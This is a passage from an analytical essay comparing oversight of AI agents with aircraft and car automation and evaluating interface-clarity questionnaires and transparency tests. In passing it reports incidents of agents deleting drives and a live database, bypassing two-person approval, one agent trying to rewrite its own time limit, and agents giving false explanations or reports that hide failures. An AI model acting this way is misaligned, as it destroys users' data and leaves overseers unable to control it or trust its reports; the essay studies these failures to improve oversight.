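| What the display shows | A label for each active mode | Icons that differ between makers | Often the permission mode, rarely which instructions still apply |
| Time to intervene | Seconds to minutes | Usually seconds | Anything from none to several hours |
| Training | Compulsory for each aircraft type | A brief explanation, if any | None required |
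| Undoing an action | The crew can often recover, given enough height and speed | The driver can often recover, given enough room | Easy for a tracked file edit, impossible for a sent email |

Like an airliner, an AI agent has many states, some of which change without a command. Its supervisor may be untrained and alone, as in a car.

Agents differ most from aircraft and cars in whether anyone can undo their actions. A pilot or driver whose vehicle does something unexpected usually has a moment to correct it, and nine in ten of the surprises that Dutch pilots reported never put the aircraft into an undesired state. An agent's unexpected action may itself be the harm. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts at recovery mostly failed. They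 point out that nobody can add an undo button afterwards, because reversal depends on what the action left intact.

An agent's supervisor is sometimes better off than a pilot because the agent's mistakes can be undone. A developer whose agent works on a copy of the code can discard a day of bad work and lose only that day. The students who used OpenClaw seemed to respond to whether a mistake could be undone. Their trust in it averaged 3.10 out of 5 for the email and at least 3.80 for the other four jobs, including checking an assignment before submission, which Pochampally and colleagues had classed as the job with the highest stakes. A student could check the agent's choice of file before submitting it, but could not take back the email once it was sent.

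### The case for applying the findings

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's irony applies fully to agents: "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent chooses and carries out many steps by itself, so no test before release can cover every sequence, and someone has to watch while it works. The agent produces reasoning, plans and tool requests faster than anyone can review them, and it asks for approval so often that people stop paying close attention to the requests. Their skill and grasp of the situation also fade, as they did for Bainbridge's operators, which leaves them badly prepared for a rare failure.

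Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plant operators did not face, though they do not show it happening. Developers may use people's approvals to train or judge later versions of an agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful checking even less likely.

Older human-factors work supports the point about thin feedback. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed the trouble with automation on inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than on too much automation. In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt likewise trace problems to how automation changes the type and amount of feedback operators receive. In its guidance for designers, the FAA says that awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively", and calls for users to have meaningful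 tasks however automated the system is. Someone who gives an agent a job and comes back an hour later has had no such task during that hour.

An agent with a long record of success may be harder to supervise than a poor one. Passi and Singh (2026) make this argument in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Friedrichsen gives an example in *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on office work. An agent submits a plan for approval, often more than 50 or 100 lines long and written in the same confident tone throughout. Most plans are fine, so a reader who has approved dozens is likely to miss the one with a bad inference somewhere after line 123. Friedrichsen calls this probably the worst possible interface for catching rare errors.

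Studies of AI agents give the argument only limited support. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite on fading skills comes from people using chatbots and other aids, including a study of brain activity during essay writing. Their most direct evidence comes from experienced developers, who treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers' supervision as a set of ad hoc practices that are still changing, so current habits may not last.

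Many agents also run only briefly on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran at most ten steps before someone intervened. Short runs leave less time for the overseer's attention to drift, but they also mean more requests to approve.

The argument also supports complacency more directly than mode confusion.

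### No fixed list of modes

Wang and colleagues note that researchers developed the ideas of mode error and automation surprise for trained operators of machines with fixed functions. An autopilot in vertical speed mode with a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute selected will try to descend at that rate every time, so a pilot who knows the mode and the target can predict what the aircraft will do.

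Agents are less predictable than cockpit or driving automation. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mainly American, British and NATO ones, to identify the assumptions behind each. Testers usually assume that they can divide a system's behaviour into classes and test an example of each, that repeated trials sample the same stable process, and that the system's objective stays fixed. All three assumptions are less reliable for agents. An agent decides its course of action as it goes, using whatever tools it has. Repeated runs can differ even under settings that should make them identical, and a small early difference can change every later step. The agent also breaks its goal into smaller ones and revises them along the way.

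In one scenario invented by Richard and colleagues, a military planning system changes its priorities. The commander would see the same change whether the system had responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. Richard and colleagues inferred these difficulties mostly from the design of agents and did not test any, but the variation between runs is well documented.

A supervisor can be right about every state of an agent and still be surprised, because the agent's behavior can vary within the same state. A better mode display would not prevent this kind of surprise, and practice may not help much either. Drivers' mistakes about modes tended to come early in a drive or at a first handover, but *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of people using language models in their jobs, found that the surprises continued after repeated use.

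The cockpit and driving findings apply best to the agent's harness, which has discrete modes even if the model does not. A user can be plainly right or wrong about which permission mode is on, just as a pilot can be about vertical speed mode.

A pilot can tell from an autopilot's mode what the aircraft will do, but a user can tell from an agent's permission mode only what the agent may do without asking. A user who correctly reads "accept edits on" still does not know which files the agent will edit. In auto mode, where a classifier checks the riskier actions, the user cannot even be sure which actions the agent will be allowed to take.

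The agent must also be unable to change the setting. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, whose testers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A limit that the agent can rewrite works more like an instruction than a mode, and a supervisor who relies on it may be mistaken even though the display has not changed.

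### Time to intervene

Friedrichsen raises another objection to his own comparison. Operators of industrial plants may have seconds to prevent an accident, while office work seldom has such deadlines. A developer can leave an agent's changes unmerged overnight and read them in the morning. In that case, a false belief about the agent's state may do no harm, because the developer will discover it before anything depends on it.

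He replies that companies buy agents for speed. If an agent works several times faster than a person, its supervisor must either understand the work at that pace or slow the agent down and lose the benefit. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced about 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about 5. An hour of continuous output would take between six and nine hours to read. Agents do not produce text continuously, and nobody needs to read all of it, but a supervisor who keeps up must be skipping most of it.

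A single action can also be too fast for anyone to stop. In another of Wang's cases, an agent in the code editor Cursor used an access token meant for managing web domains to delete a company's live database and its backups. This took about nine seconds, whereas the Air Inter crew had most of a minute to react. Of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, 60 involved a visible failure that nobody had a real chance to stop, and in 54 of those the agent was working largely by itself. The collection includes only incidents that people chose to publicise, so these counts don't measure how often such failures happen.

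The user therefore has this spare time only if the agent waits before its action takes effect. For example, they can take as long as they like to check an email if the agent leaves it as a draft instead of sending it at once. Designers can decide whether an agent waits, but nobody can pause an aircraft in flight.

### Asking the agent to explain itself

Users can ask an AI agent why it did something and get an answer, which pilots could not do with an autopilot. A user who is unsure whether the agent still has an instruction can also ask, so this ability might seem to make up for a poor display.

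The agent's answer, like its final report, is text from the model and may be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that hid failures.

An honest-sounding answer may also repeat the mistake the user is trying to find. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that keep taking actions that fit their own reasoning but not the actual state of the system. Such an agent's explanations will fit the same reasoning. Alexey Grigorev made the same mistake about the servers as his agent, so he would have had no reason to object to its explanation.

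How useful an answer is depends on whether the user can check it against something else.

| Question to the agent | What the user can check the answer against |
|---|---|
| Can you delete files without asking me? | The harness's permission settings |
| What have you changed? | The diff and the log of commands |
| Which of my instructions do you still have? | The text that the harness sends to the model, if the user can see it |
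| What will you do next? | Only what the agent then does |
| Why did you delete that? | Nothing conclusive |

The user could read a record directly if one exists, though a summary may help them know where to look. Without a record, the agent is guessing, though its answer sounds like a report. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing how reliable an agent's accounts are by giving it tasks it cannot complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it admits this. It would be sensible to run this test before relying on the agent's explanations. They also warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust, so a user who asks and gets a false answer may be worse off than one who remained unsure.

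### What would settle the three claims

The claim that people supervising AI agents make the same error needs the least evidence. Showing it requires a record of what the supervisor believed, made before the outcome was known, and an independent record of the agent's actual state. A few clear mismatches would show that the error exists, and a larger sample of ordinary users would show how common it is. The incidents so far don't meet this standard because people described their beliefs afterwards. Even so, the claim is very probably true of permission modes, which work much like the modes that pilots and drivers misread.

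To show that the causes are the same, researchers would have to vary one suspected cause at a time. For instance, they could give three groups the same agent and task. The permission mode would change by the user's own choice in the first group, as a side effect of clicking "don't ask again" in the second, and without any command in the third. If the aviation account is right, false beliefs about the mode should be least common in the first group. To test the claim about long success, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks and measure how much they check the agent while its reliability stays constant. The insurance institute's month-long study of ten drivers is a small model for this. The causes probably overlap only in part, because autopilots have no close counterpart to agents' disobedience, false reports and variation between runs.

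Remedies borrowed from cockpits and cars need their own trials with AI agents, and those trials should measure false beliefs and missed failures rather than how much people like the interface. Several already look doubtful. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events that an operator must notice quickly, but Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 56 per cent accepted an agent's malicious code even after an explicit warning from a monitor. Cross-checking by a second person can also fail in a new way. Wang and colleagues report that Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

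Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, proposes borrowing ecological interface design, a method used for control rooms such as those of nuclear plants. Its displays show how the whole system fits together, from its purpose down to its physical parts. For an agent, the display would be a live map linking the user's goal to the agent's sub-goals, tools and actions, and the user would approve the sub-goals before the agent acted on them. He does not test the proposal. A nuclear plant's display draws on sensors and known physical limits, but the goals shown on an agent's map would have to come largely from the model's own account, which could be wrong in the same way as any other explanation it gives.

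Training is also hard to transfer to AI agents. Friedrichsen repeats Bainbridge's point that operators cannot rehearse unknown faults in a simulator, and adds that as agents improve, their supervisors will have to handle increasingly unusual faults. An agent's harness may also change too often for anyone to keep retraining its users.

Limits that the harness enforces are more promising because, like the A320's redesigned window, they help whatever caused the error.

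### Supervising several agents at once

Everything so far assumes one person and one agent, but many developers now run several. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, who most commonly ran three agents at once. The most that each developer had run on their own screens ranged from three to eight, and one also described giving small jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

A supervisor of three agents has to keep track of three goals, three permission modes and three sets of instructions, and remember which window belongs to which agent. A developer can know that one agent asks before editing and wrongly assume that another does too. One interviewee returned to an earlier session and "couldn't remember or even find" what they had told the agent to do. Others found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they had not seen. Sixteen developers later tried the researchers'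 dashboard. Before they did, 11 said they had missed changes in an agent's status, and 15 said they had trouble reconstructing its decisions.

The most relevant older research is on people who supervise several robots or vehicles, rather than on airline crews. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which supervision got worse as one operator took on more machines under time pressure. How well people took over depended heavily on how much time they had, often more than on their experience. If that also holds for AI agents, skill alone may not be enough for developers to take over well.

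With the dashboard, people ran an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest, compared with 2.31 without it. A tool that makes agents easier to follow may lead people to run more of them until their attention is as stretched as before. Participants felt more aware with the dashboard, but not significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The tasks did not require them to review or merge the code, which is much of the work of supervision.

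*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the end point "oversight saturation", in which agents' activity outruns human review. This can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails. Small differences between agents also matter more at this scale. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time could therefore handle about a third more work from the second system, a difference not apparent from the accuracy figures.

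One person cannot supervise hundreds of agents in detail and must instead decide which ones deserve attention. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes rules for when an agent must refer a decision to a person, perhaps with automated supervisors in between. Such rules would reduce the person's workload, but they would also add another state that the person could misjudge. A person who receives no referrals may conclude that all is well when the relevant rule is off or does not cover the problem.

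Agents can also go wrong as a group. In another invented scenario from Richard and colleagues, three agents separately plan a military operation's supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different timetables and positions for the same forces. A supervisor who understood what each agent was doing could still misjudge what they would do together.

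## Questionnaires that ask whether an interface is clear

A standard questionnaire lets designers compare how clear test users find different interfaces. Car regulators also need a standard test, because a core requirement for the information a car displays is that it should be "clear and unambiguous". They had no agreed way to test for this, so the Dutch infrastructure ministry asked the research organisation TNO to define the phrase and find a way to measure it.

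Souman, Post and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a measurement scale to assess Automated Driving System HMIs*, call information clear and unambiguous when it allows the user to perceive and understand it "correctly and timely" in every relevant situation. They then built a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with nine statements about how clear the information seems. These ratings don't measure whether people perceive and understand the information correctly.

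They had first looked for an existing test. European rules for large aircraft use the same phrase about cockpits, but leave each manufacturer to agree its own tests with the regulator. The experts they interviewed disagreed about whether to test ordinary users at all. Richard Schram, technical director of the car safety organisation Euro NCAP, opposed it because a display that is clear to a brand's existing customers may puzzle newcomers. He also saw no risk of mode confusion at Level 2, since the driver is always responsible there. But a driver who is responsible for the car can still be wrong about what it is doing, as Wilson's Tesla drivers were when they thought it was steering. Elmer van Grondelle, who teaches car design at Delft, thought only tests with users could show whether people understood a display.

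### From 24 statements to nine

The researchers asked seven experts to rank 24 statements. They dropped those the experts disagreed about, removed near-duplicates and kept the 15 that ranked highest. One of the excluded statements, "It is easy to misunderstand this information", came closer than most to addressing error.

Next, 99 people in the Netherlands rated six pictures of a car's dashboard online, using the 15 statements and a scale from 1 to 7. Each picture showed a different assistance system, such as cruise control or a lane departure warning. TNO had designed three to be quite clear and three to be less clear, for instance by making an icon small and leaving it unexplained. Each picture came with a short description of the system, so respondents could judge whether an icon suited a meaning they already knew. This was easier than a driver's task of working out the meaning from the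 icon.

The six displays' average scores ranged from 4.40 to 5.73, all above the midpoint of 4. Eight of the 15 pairs of displays differed reliably. Souman and colleagues list the averages by number and not by system, so readers cannot tell whether the three displays meant to be clear scored highest.

The answers also showed which statements were redundant. For example, answers to "I am confused by this information" and "The information is confusing" correlated at 0.85, so the researchers kept only the second statement. Removing six such statements left nine. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, divided the nine into two groups, with one statement belonging partly to both.

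| Group | Number of statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 5 | "The information is ambiguous"; "The information can have multiple meanings" |
| Perception | 3 | "The information is legible"; "The information is easy to perceive" |
| Both | 1 | "I can quickly comprehend this information" |

TNO's nine statements together had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.93 out of a possible 1. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of statements. For k statements with an average correlation of r, it is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The average correlation between the nine statements is about 0.59, which gives (9 × 0.59) / (1 + 8 × 0.59), or 0.93.

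The formula does not account for what the display actually meant, so people who had all misread it could produce the same figure if each answered the nine statements consistently. High reliability is still worth having, because a questionnaire whose statements contradict each other measures nothing in particular, but it is not evidence that people understood the display.

### Three filmed changes of control

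A still picture cannot show a car taking over from the driver or handing back control, so the next study used one-minute films. Each combined real motorway traffic, as seen through the windscreen, with a dashboard and steering wheel below. The viewers were 12 students in Eindhoven and 11 mostly older people from TNO's list of volunteers.

| Change of control | What the driver must do afterwards |
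|---|---|
| Level 3 to manual driving, because the road is wet | Steer, brake and watch the road |
| Manual driving to Level 3 | None of these |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | None of these |

TNO made a clear and an unclear version of each film. The clear version gave a specific reason for the change of control. Its symbols were conspicuous and followed the international standard, its colours were consistent, and any sounds matched the picture. The unclear version broke these rules. Every participant saw all three changes of control but only one version of each, so about a dozen people saw each version.

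Participants rated the clear versions higher for both perception and comprehension, and both differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.0001). The gap in comprehension was smaller for the change from Level 2 to Level 3. Participants also picked three of 20 words to describe each display, and they picked more positive words for the clear versions.

However, even the unclear versions averaged above neutral for comprehension. If TNO had used neutral as the pass mark, it would have passed displays it had deliberately made unclear.

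Participants also answered three factual questions about whether they still needed to steer "(when necessary)", brake, and pay attention after the change of control. The correct answer to all three was yes after the return to manual driving and no after the other two changes. Participants did better when the correct answer was yes, but their scores did not differ clearly between the clear and unclear versions.

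Souman and colleagues attribute this to habit, since drivers are used to watching the road and a brief introduction to automated driving had not persuaded these participants that they could stop. The scores fit that explanation, because anyone who always answered yes would be right about the wet road whichever version they saw, and wrong about the other two films. The wording of the question probably added to the problem, since someone could reasonably say that a driver always needs to brake when braking is necessary.

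Another possibility is that the clear versions did not tell people what they needed to know. A person who thinks they must still steer after the car has taken over misunderstands the mode, even if the mistake is a safe one. One viewer of the clear version of the change from manual driving to Level 3 thought the car was "taking over some function from me, maybe a following system", when it was taking over all the driving. If many viewers thought something similar, the questions were working and the ratings were misleading.

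The study cannot settle this, because TNO's other measure of understanding did not work well either. Participants described each film and explained what they thought it meant, and two raters scored their answers. The raters agreed hardly more often than chance on the descriptions (a kappa of 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and better on the explanations (0.53). The raters' scores suggested that people had badly misunderstood the unclear version of the change from manual driving to Level 3, but the researchers did not trust the scores enough to analyse them further.

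They propose two ways to improve the questions. Participants could first experience automated driving in a simulator, which might weaken the habit of answering yes. Or researchers could write questions for the particular system, such as whether the driver may read a book while it is on. Specific questions would probably work better, but each system would need its own set, and TNO had wanted one test that suited every system.

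*Automated Driving System HMIs* (2024), a later conference paper on the same work, reports in its abstract that the nine statements distinguish good designs from bad "in terms of user perception and comprehension". The abstract does not mention the questions about steering, braking and attention. "Comprehension" here means that people rated the better displays as easier to understand, but a reader could easily take it to mean that they actually understood them better.

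### No pass mark

Souman and colleagues conclude that a score from their questionnaire is meaningful only when compared with another interface's score. A rating of 5 out of 7 depends on what each person considers a clear display, and the researchers gave participants no standard to judge by. Participants may also have rated the parts instead of the whole. A dashboard with four easily recognised icons may get a good score even if their combined meaning is unclear.

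The researchers suggest using a benchmark instead of a pass mark. A representative group of users would rate an interface that everyone agrees is good, and a new design would have to score at least as well. Regulators could use this rule, but someone must first establish that the benchmark interface is good, which ratings alone cannot do. Otherwise, a misleading new display could pass by seeming as clear as a misleading old one. Familiarity could also distort the comparison, since people may prefer symbols they have seen before. The researchers don't know whether one benchmark could work for every kind of automation.

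An average score can also hide one group's confusion. If drivers who have used assistance systems for years find a new display obvious and newcomers find it baffling, the mean may still look acceptable. Souman and colleagues therefore advise reporting the groups separately. A follow-up project, *Clear and Unambiguous HMIs*, published by the Dutch roads and waterways agency Rijkswaterstaat, set out to test the questionnaire on realistic designs and with different groups of users.

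Souman and colleagues say that the questionnaire may be enough if its ratings strongly predict what drivers do. Otherwise, each new system may need its own test of driving performance.

### Scales for other technologies

TNO's statements are about the information on a display. Other scales are about the system behind it, so they also work for technologies that have no dashboard. *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness* (Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, 2024) tests a six-statement scale called SIPA. The scale follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and measures whether people feel able to perceive, understand and predict how a system processes information. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Transparency of Robots Scale, or TOROS. *Development and validation of the TechTra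 Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) presents two scales for any product, one for how transparent it seems and the other for how transparent people want it to be.

| | SIPA | TOROS | TechTra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 6 | 26 | 10 on each scale |
| Dimensions | Transparency, understandability, predictability | Illegibility, explainability, predictability | One overall score, covering aspects from how the product works to what personal data it uses |
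| Sample statement | "The system's information processing was predictable for me" (translated from German) | "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me" | "It seems transparent to me what the technological product is doing at the moment" |
| People in the validation studies | 317 users of a Covid contact-tracing app, 230 Spotify users | 322 who saw pictures of a robot, 901 who saw a video | 191 who rated three technologies, 23 design professionals, 73 who talked to a robot |
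| What researchers compared the ratings with | Ratings of trust, usefulness and confidence | Ratings of trust, acceptance and anxiety | Other ratings of transparency, attractiveness and ease of use |
| Checked against correct answers | No | No | No |

All three scales are highly consistent, and they mostly correlate with other ratings as their designers expected. For instance, people who found the contact-tracing app clearer also tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.53. But none of these validation studies asked people what the system was doing and checked their answers. Spotify users, for example, only rated how well they understood the way it chose songs. Schrills has also applied the idea behind SIPA in studies of insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which form part of his dissertation, *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks* (2025).

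Small changes in wording can alter what such a scale measures. Schrills and colleagues also wrote a version of SIPA in plainer language and gave both versions to the same 230 Spotify users. Each version was very consistent, with reliabilities of 0.91 and 0.89, but the two correlated at only 0.52. If they measured the same thing, the correlation could have been as high as about 0.90, the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

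Some of that gap may have arisen because people answered other questionnaires in between and changed their minds. The researchers suspect the wording contributed, because more statements in the plain version began with "I" and so invited people to judge themselves. Scores on the plain version were related to how much people enjoy technology in general (0.33), but scores on the original were not reliably related to it. Someone who feels good with gadgets might therefore rate an obscure system as clear.

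Liking a product may have a similar effect. When Hein and colleagues asked people about a washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot, the correlation between favourable attitudes and transparency ratings was 0.40. This could mean that people like products they understand, but it could also mean that they rate a product as more transparent because they like it.

### Ratings after an explanation

Ratings respond strongly to explanations. In the first TOROS experiment, people saw pictures of a robot heading for its charging station. The researchers separately varied whether the robot explained itself, whether its behaviour was easy to read and whether it was easy to predict. All three raised the ratings. After the researchers had set other influences aside, the explanation accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in how predictable people found the robot, while making the robot more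 predictable accounted for only 7 per cent.

An explanation may help people predict a robot if it tells them where the robot is going, or it may just leave a good impression that raises every rating. To find out which, the researchers would have had to ask people what the robot would do next. Without that test, a designer cannot conclude from a higher predictability score that users have become better at predicting the robot.

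Hein and colleagues' last study shows more plainly that explanations can raise transparency ratings. In a laboratory, 73 people talked to a humanoid robot called Pepper, which guessed their age and identified a flower they held up. For about half of them, the robot also explained how it had worked out the answers. Those who heard the explanations rated its transparency 4.69 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.96 for the others, and gave higher ratings on all ten statements. One participant wrote that the robot had "precisely explained how he managed to do so".

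A researcher in the next room was actually controlling the robot. The researcher took each person's age from a form the person had filled in earlier and added one year to make it look like a guess. The researcher also identified the flower, over a video link.

Hein and colleagues reasonably take the higher ratings as evidence that their scale is sensitive to changes in design. They needed the pretence so that everyone would have the same conversation, and a true explanation might have raised the ratings just as much. But the participants who gave the higher ratings had been told something false about how the robot worked. Someone reading only the scores would think the explanation had made the robot easier to understand. An AI agent's fluent but false report of its work could raise its ratings in the same way.

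Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their scales cannot determine whether a product gives people an accurate idea of how it works, and that finding out requires questions about what people know. They also note that users who have misunderstood a product may not feel that it lacks transparency.

Their second scale, on what people want to know, has a related weakness. Participants in the robot study most wanted to know how far they could trust the robot (6.45 out of 7) and what personal data it used (6.22). They cared less about what it would do next (5.42), and one participant thought that announcing this would make a conversation feel unnatural. That is reasonable for a conversation about flowers, but for someone supervising a machine that acts by itself, the next action is among the most important things to know. A designer who relied on what people say they want might leave it out.

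### What users can and cannot report

Ratings are useful when people know they are confused. After the unclear version of the change from manual driving to Level 3, one of TNO's participants described an alert showing a car with a traffic cone on it and said, "Meaning is unclear. The sound suggests that something is wrong with the car". The car was actually offering to drive. If this person gave a low score, the designers would be right to suspect a problem, and the separate statements could help them see whether the person had trouble reading the display or understanding it.

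Ratings can also show which of two designs people find clearer, as they did with TNO's films. Collecting them takes little effort early on, when a team has several sketches and no working system to test. But TNO's clear and unclear versions differed in many ways, so the study does not show that the questionnaire could separate two competent designs that differ in one icon.

Ratings don't reveal confident mistakes because the people misled by an ambiguous display are the least likely to call it ambiguous. To agree with TNO's statement "The information can have multiple meanings", a person has to have thought of at least two meanings. If the captain of Air Inter 148 believed he was in flight path angle mode, the number in the window had only one meaning for him, and he would have called it unambiguous.

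This can give the worse design a higher rating. Suppose 20 people try two displays, and 12 of them understand each one. The people who understand a display rate its clarity 6 out of 7. With display A, the other eight know they don't understand it and rate it 2. With display B, the other eight are wrong but sure they understand, and rate it 6. Display A then averages 4.4 and display B averages 6, although equal numbers of people understood them.

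| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| People who understand | 12 | 12 |
| People who know they are lost | 8 | 0 |
| People who are wrong but confident | 0 | 8 |
| Average rating | 4.4 | 6.0 |

Display B scores much higher, although it informs no more people than display A. It is also more dangerous, because people who know they are lost may look again or ask someone, while those who feel certain have no reason to. Something similar may have happened when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display for a browser agent, which left people who had missed an error more confident that the agent was right.

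Asking people to explain in their own words what a display means would reveal some of these mistakes. One of TNO's participants thought the unclear warning about the wet road meant that the driver should grip the wheel better to make an error go away, and a rating would not have shown this. Such answers take work to score, as TNO found, but a designer can learn a good deal just from reading 20 of them.

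A high rating becomes informative when the person's answer can also be checked, because the two together can reveal someone who feels certain but is wrong. Schrills and colleagues recommend comparing people's SIPA ratings with their performance after they have heard an explanation, to see whether it has given them a false impression of how much they know.

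## A test that compares felt with actual understanding

One way to catch confident mistakes is to ask people whether they understand a display and then quiz them on it. Liu, Figalová and Bengler did this with the dashboards of Level 2 cars in *Transparency Assessment on Level 2 Automated Vehicle HMIs* (2022), where HMIs are human-machine interfaces. They wanted a standard test that didn't depend on ratings or on how much information a display showed, and they called its score functional transparency.

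### From a click to a score

The participant sees a picture of a dashboard on a computer, with two buttons. One says "Yes, I understand" and the other "No, I do not understand". The participant has to choose as fast as possible, according to whether they feel able to answer questions about the car's state. Then come five questions, each with the options yes, no and uncertain:

- Is the car controlling its speed?
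- Is the car steering?
- Has the car detected a vehicle in front?
- Has the car detected the lane markings?
- Can the driver switch on the assistance that combines speed and steering?

The formula comes from software research, where it measured how well programmers understood pieces of code. Anyone who clicks "No" scores 0. For everyone else,

score = AU × (1 − T / Tmax)

AU (actual understanding) is the share of the five questions the person answered correctly. T is the time they took to click "Yes", and Tmax is the longest time anyone took. Before the test, participants clicked the buttons under a dummy picture so the researchers could correct for slow reactions and slow internet connections.

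Suppose someone clicks "Yes" after 6 seconds and answers four of the five questions correctly, so their AU is 0.8. If the slowest participant took 20 seconds, this person used 6/20, or 0.3, of the maximum time. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.7, and the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A perfect score of 1 would require five correct answers and a response time of zero.

### What 33 people scored

The pictures came from a BMW 3 Series, a Tesla Model 3 and a VW Passat, with 11 from each car covering situations from no assistance to full Level 2 driving. The 33 participants each saw ten of the 33 pictures, chosen at random. After each picture they also rated how easy the display was to understand, and the researchers converted those ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

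| Display | Drivers | Average score | Average self-rated clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | Experienced | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| BMW | Novice | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Tesla | Experienced | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Tesla | Novice | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| VW | Experienced | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| VW | Novice | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Scores did not differ significantly between the three makes. Liu and colleagues suggest that all three displays were hard to understand, since the scores were low throughout. But because the formula counts time, even people who understand everything can score low. Someone who answers all five questions correctly in half the maximum time gets only 0.5, which is above every average in the table.

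One of the paper's reviewers pointed out a more basic problem in published comments, which is that nobody had established beforehand that one of the displays was clearer than the others. The result could therefore mean either that the test is insensitive or that the displays are about equally clear, and there is no way to tell which from the study. The Dutch researchers avoided this problem by making deliberately clear and unclear films for their questionnaire.

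Drivers who had used such assistance at least sometimes in the past year did score higher than the rest, by 0.12 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.22). One more correct answer, clicked after 8 of the 20 seconds allowed, would raise a driver's score by the same amount. The 0.12 appears to be the gap for the BMW, the baseline in the statistical model. The gap was 0.06 for the Tesla and 0.14 for the VW, so the average is nearer 0.11. Only four of the experienced drivers had used BMW's system and only four had used Tesla's, so much of what they knew must have come from other cars.

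Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score measures what it should, because people who know such systems ought to understand them better. This is some evidence, but experienced drivers might just click sooner, and the published averages do not separate speed from accuracy.

The scores and self-ratings had a correlation of only 0.25, or about 6 per cent of shared variation. A correlation of 1 would mean that they put people's answers in exactly the same order. Novices rated the BMW's display slightly clearer than experienced drivers did, but scored 0.13 lower. The Tesla showed the same pattern more weakly. The differences in rating are too small to support firm conclusions, but a carmaker that had collected only ratings would have had no reason to think that novices needed more help with the BMW.

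### Which icons misled people

At the end, participants saw one display from each make, with its icons numbered, and picked the icons they had relied on for each question. This may be the most useful part of the study for a designer.

An average score would not show two mistakes that people made with the VW display. Some took the lane assist icon to mean that the car was steering. Lane assist steers only when the car is about to cross a line, so a driver who made this mistake on the road might let go of the wheel while the car was not steering. A fair number of people also used a small picture of a car to decide whether the system had detected a vehicle ahead, but that picture stays on whether or not there is one.

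This part also exposed a problem with the fifth question. Liu and colleagues could find no icon on the BMW or VW display showing whether the driver could switch on the combined assistance, so even a participant who read either display perfectly would have had to guess. This could be seen as a fault in the test, since people lose marks for information they never had, or as a finding about the displays, since a driver needs that information. I would lean towards the second reading, except that the score then combines two faults, a misleading icon and a missing one, which a designer would fix in different ways.

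### What a single score can hide

The table below applies the formula to five invented participants, first with a slowest time of 20 seconds and then with a slowest time of 60.

| Participant | Clicks "Yes" after | Correct answers | Score if Tmax is 20 s | Score if Tmax is 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, mostly wrong | 2 s | 2 of 5 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Slow, mostly right | 11 s | 4 of 5 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
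| Very slow, all right | 20 s | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Quick, all wrong | 2 s | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks "No" | – | – | 0 | 0 |

With a maximum of 20 seconds, a hasty person who gets most of the questions wrong ties with a careful one who gets most of them right. Speed may deserve that much weight for a dashboard warning that gives the driver two seconds, but surely not for a driver deciding whether to pick up a phone.

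The formula also rewards haste, which works against its purpose. T is the time a person takes to claim understanding, which may be shorter than the time they would need to understand. Overconfident people claim early, so their scores are reduced less. If every correct answer is yes or no, somebody who clicks "Yes" at once and then tosses a coin for each answer would average nearly 0.5, which is higher than the experienced BMW group's score.

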